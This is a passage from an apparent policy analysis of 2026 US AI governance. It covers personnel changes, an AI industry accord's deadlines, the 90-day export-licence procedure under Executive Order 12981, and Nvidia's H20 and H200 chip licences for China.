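The officials involved changed again in November, when Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had carried out the June order, lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Stephen Miller had by then replaced Wiles as chief of staff. These changes removed two of the three officials who had pushed hardest for more scrutiny. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton became acting cyber director as well, while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for the Senate to confirm her. With Clayton in both posts, there is one fewer official who must be persuaded or who could object.

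Meanwhile the status quo had become more harmful. Banks, airlines and federal agencies suffered outages in the autumn after installing patches for software flaws that AI had found. Bessent had feared attacks on banks, and the outages came partly from efforts to prevent such attacks. A review that gave banks more time to repair their systems might have helped, but hurried patches can cause outages under any rule.

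On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by the end of January. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to see who is late, but missing them carries no penalty.

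Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued in May that a stable policy would have to come from Congress, which Democrats were due to control from January 2027. Two Democratic representatives had already criticised the Force for having no legal basis and perhaps no concrete protections. A law would be much harder to undo with one call than an order, but Trump could veto it.

### Export licences and the 90-day clock

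Decisions about chip exports follow a stricter procedure. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell certain advanced AI chips to China. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, gives the State, Defense and Energy Departments the right to review licence applications but sets a time limit for each step.

| Step | Time allowed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
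| Commerce checks an application and refers it to the others | 9 days | The reviewing departments receive it |
| The other departments recommend approval or refusal | 30 days | A department that stays silent counts as having no objection |
| The chair of a working-level committee, a Commerce official, settles any disagreement | 14 days | The decision stands unless a department appeals |
| Assistant secretaries hear an appeal and vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | The majority's decision stands unless a department appeals |
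| Cabinet members hear a further appeal and vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | The majority's decision stands unless a department appeals |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 days | The president decides, with no time limit |

The limits add up to 90 days. The order was still in force in 2025. No later president had revoked it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had preserved existing export orders, and Commerce's licensing regulations repeated the 90-day limit.

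This procedure deals with several problems in ordinary clearance. A department cannot block a licence by failing to answer, and one that objects must keep appealing or give way. A first appeal must be in writing and come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. Sacks held no such post in May 2026, so he could not have appealed against a chip licence.

The silence rule is weaker than it sounds because it helps Commerce rather than the exporter. A department that says nothing is treated as accepting whatever Commerce decides. If Commerce fails to act, the company does not automatically receive a licence, so the chips stay in the United States. The clock also stops in some cases, such as while officials seek assurances from a foreign government or when the applicant agrees to a delay.

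Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the government told the company that the chip would need an export licence. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences and that it was filing applications. At the start of August, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications for all kinds of exports were stuck at the Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 6 August, and the government began issuing H20 licences within days. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

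Those licences took about four weeks from Nvidia's announcement, well within the 90 days, but the limits probably had little to do with that speed. The main delay came between April and July, while the government was deciding on its policy, a stage that has no deadline. The order also doesn't mention revenue sharing, a condition that Nvidia and Trump settled outside the procedure.

The more powerful H200 went through a similar process. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. In January, the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. On 25 February, 79 days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts, but that it had not yet earned anything from them. China could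 still veto the licensed sales by refusing to let the chips in, and Nvidia said it did not know whether China would allow them.

The public does not see when Commerce registers an application or stops the clock, so these dates cannot show whether the time limits were met. They do show that the president made his decision on the H200 before the formal review, whereas under Executive Order 12981 he decides last, and only when officials below him cannot settle a dispute.

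### Number, distance or access

The two versions of the frontier model order allow an unusually close comparison because they involved the same agencies, except that the June version added the Commerce Secretary. If the number of participants had been the obstacle, the June version should have been slightly harder to adopt. The agencies' opinions also cannot have changed much in the twelve days between them.

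The length of the window and the people who had spoken to Trump most recently both changed. The change in the window suggests that the distance between the parties' positions mattered, because the text moved towards those who had objected. Only access to Trump explains why the objection succeeded so late, after months of negotiation. The two causes are hard to separate because Wiles and Bessent used their access to argue for a text that was also easier to accept.

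Access may matter less than it seems if Trump already agreed with the callers. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation", and his aides had little success persuading him that AI had serious drawbacks. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang were asking him to follow his inclination. Wiles and Bessent, who could see him far more often, got a weaker order in June and failed to get a regulator in August. A better test would be a case where someone with access persuaded Trump to restrict AI against his first instinct, and the June order is at most a modest example.

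The number of agencies could still matter in decisions that never reach a president. Most export licences are routine, and the rules on silence and appeals probably prevent many small delays in deciding them. For a decision as prominent as the June order, a rule requiring objections to be in writing and open to reply would have given Bessent a chance to answer Sacks before the ceremony. But Trump could have ignored such a rule, and in August he telephoned Zuckerberg himself.
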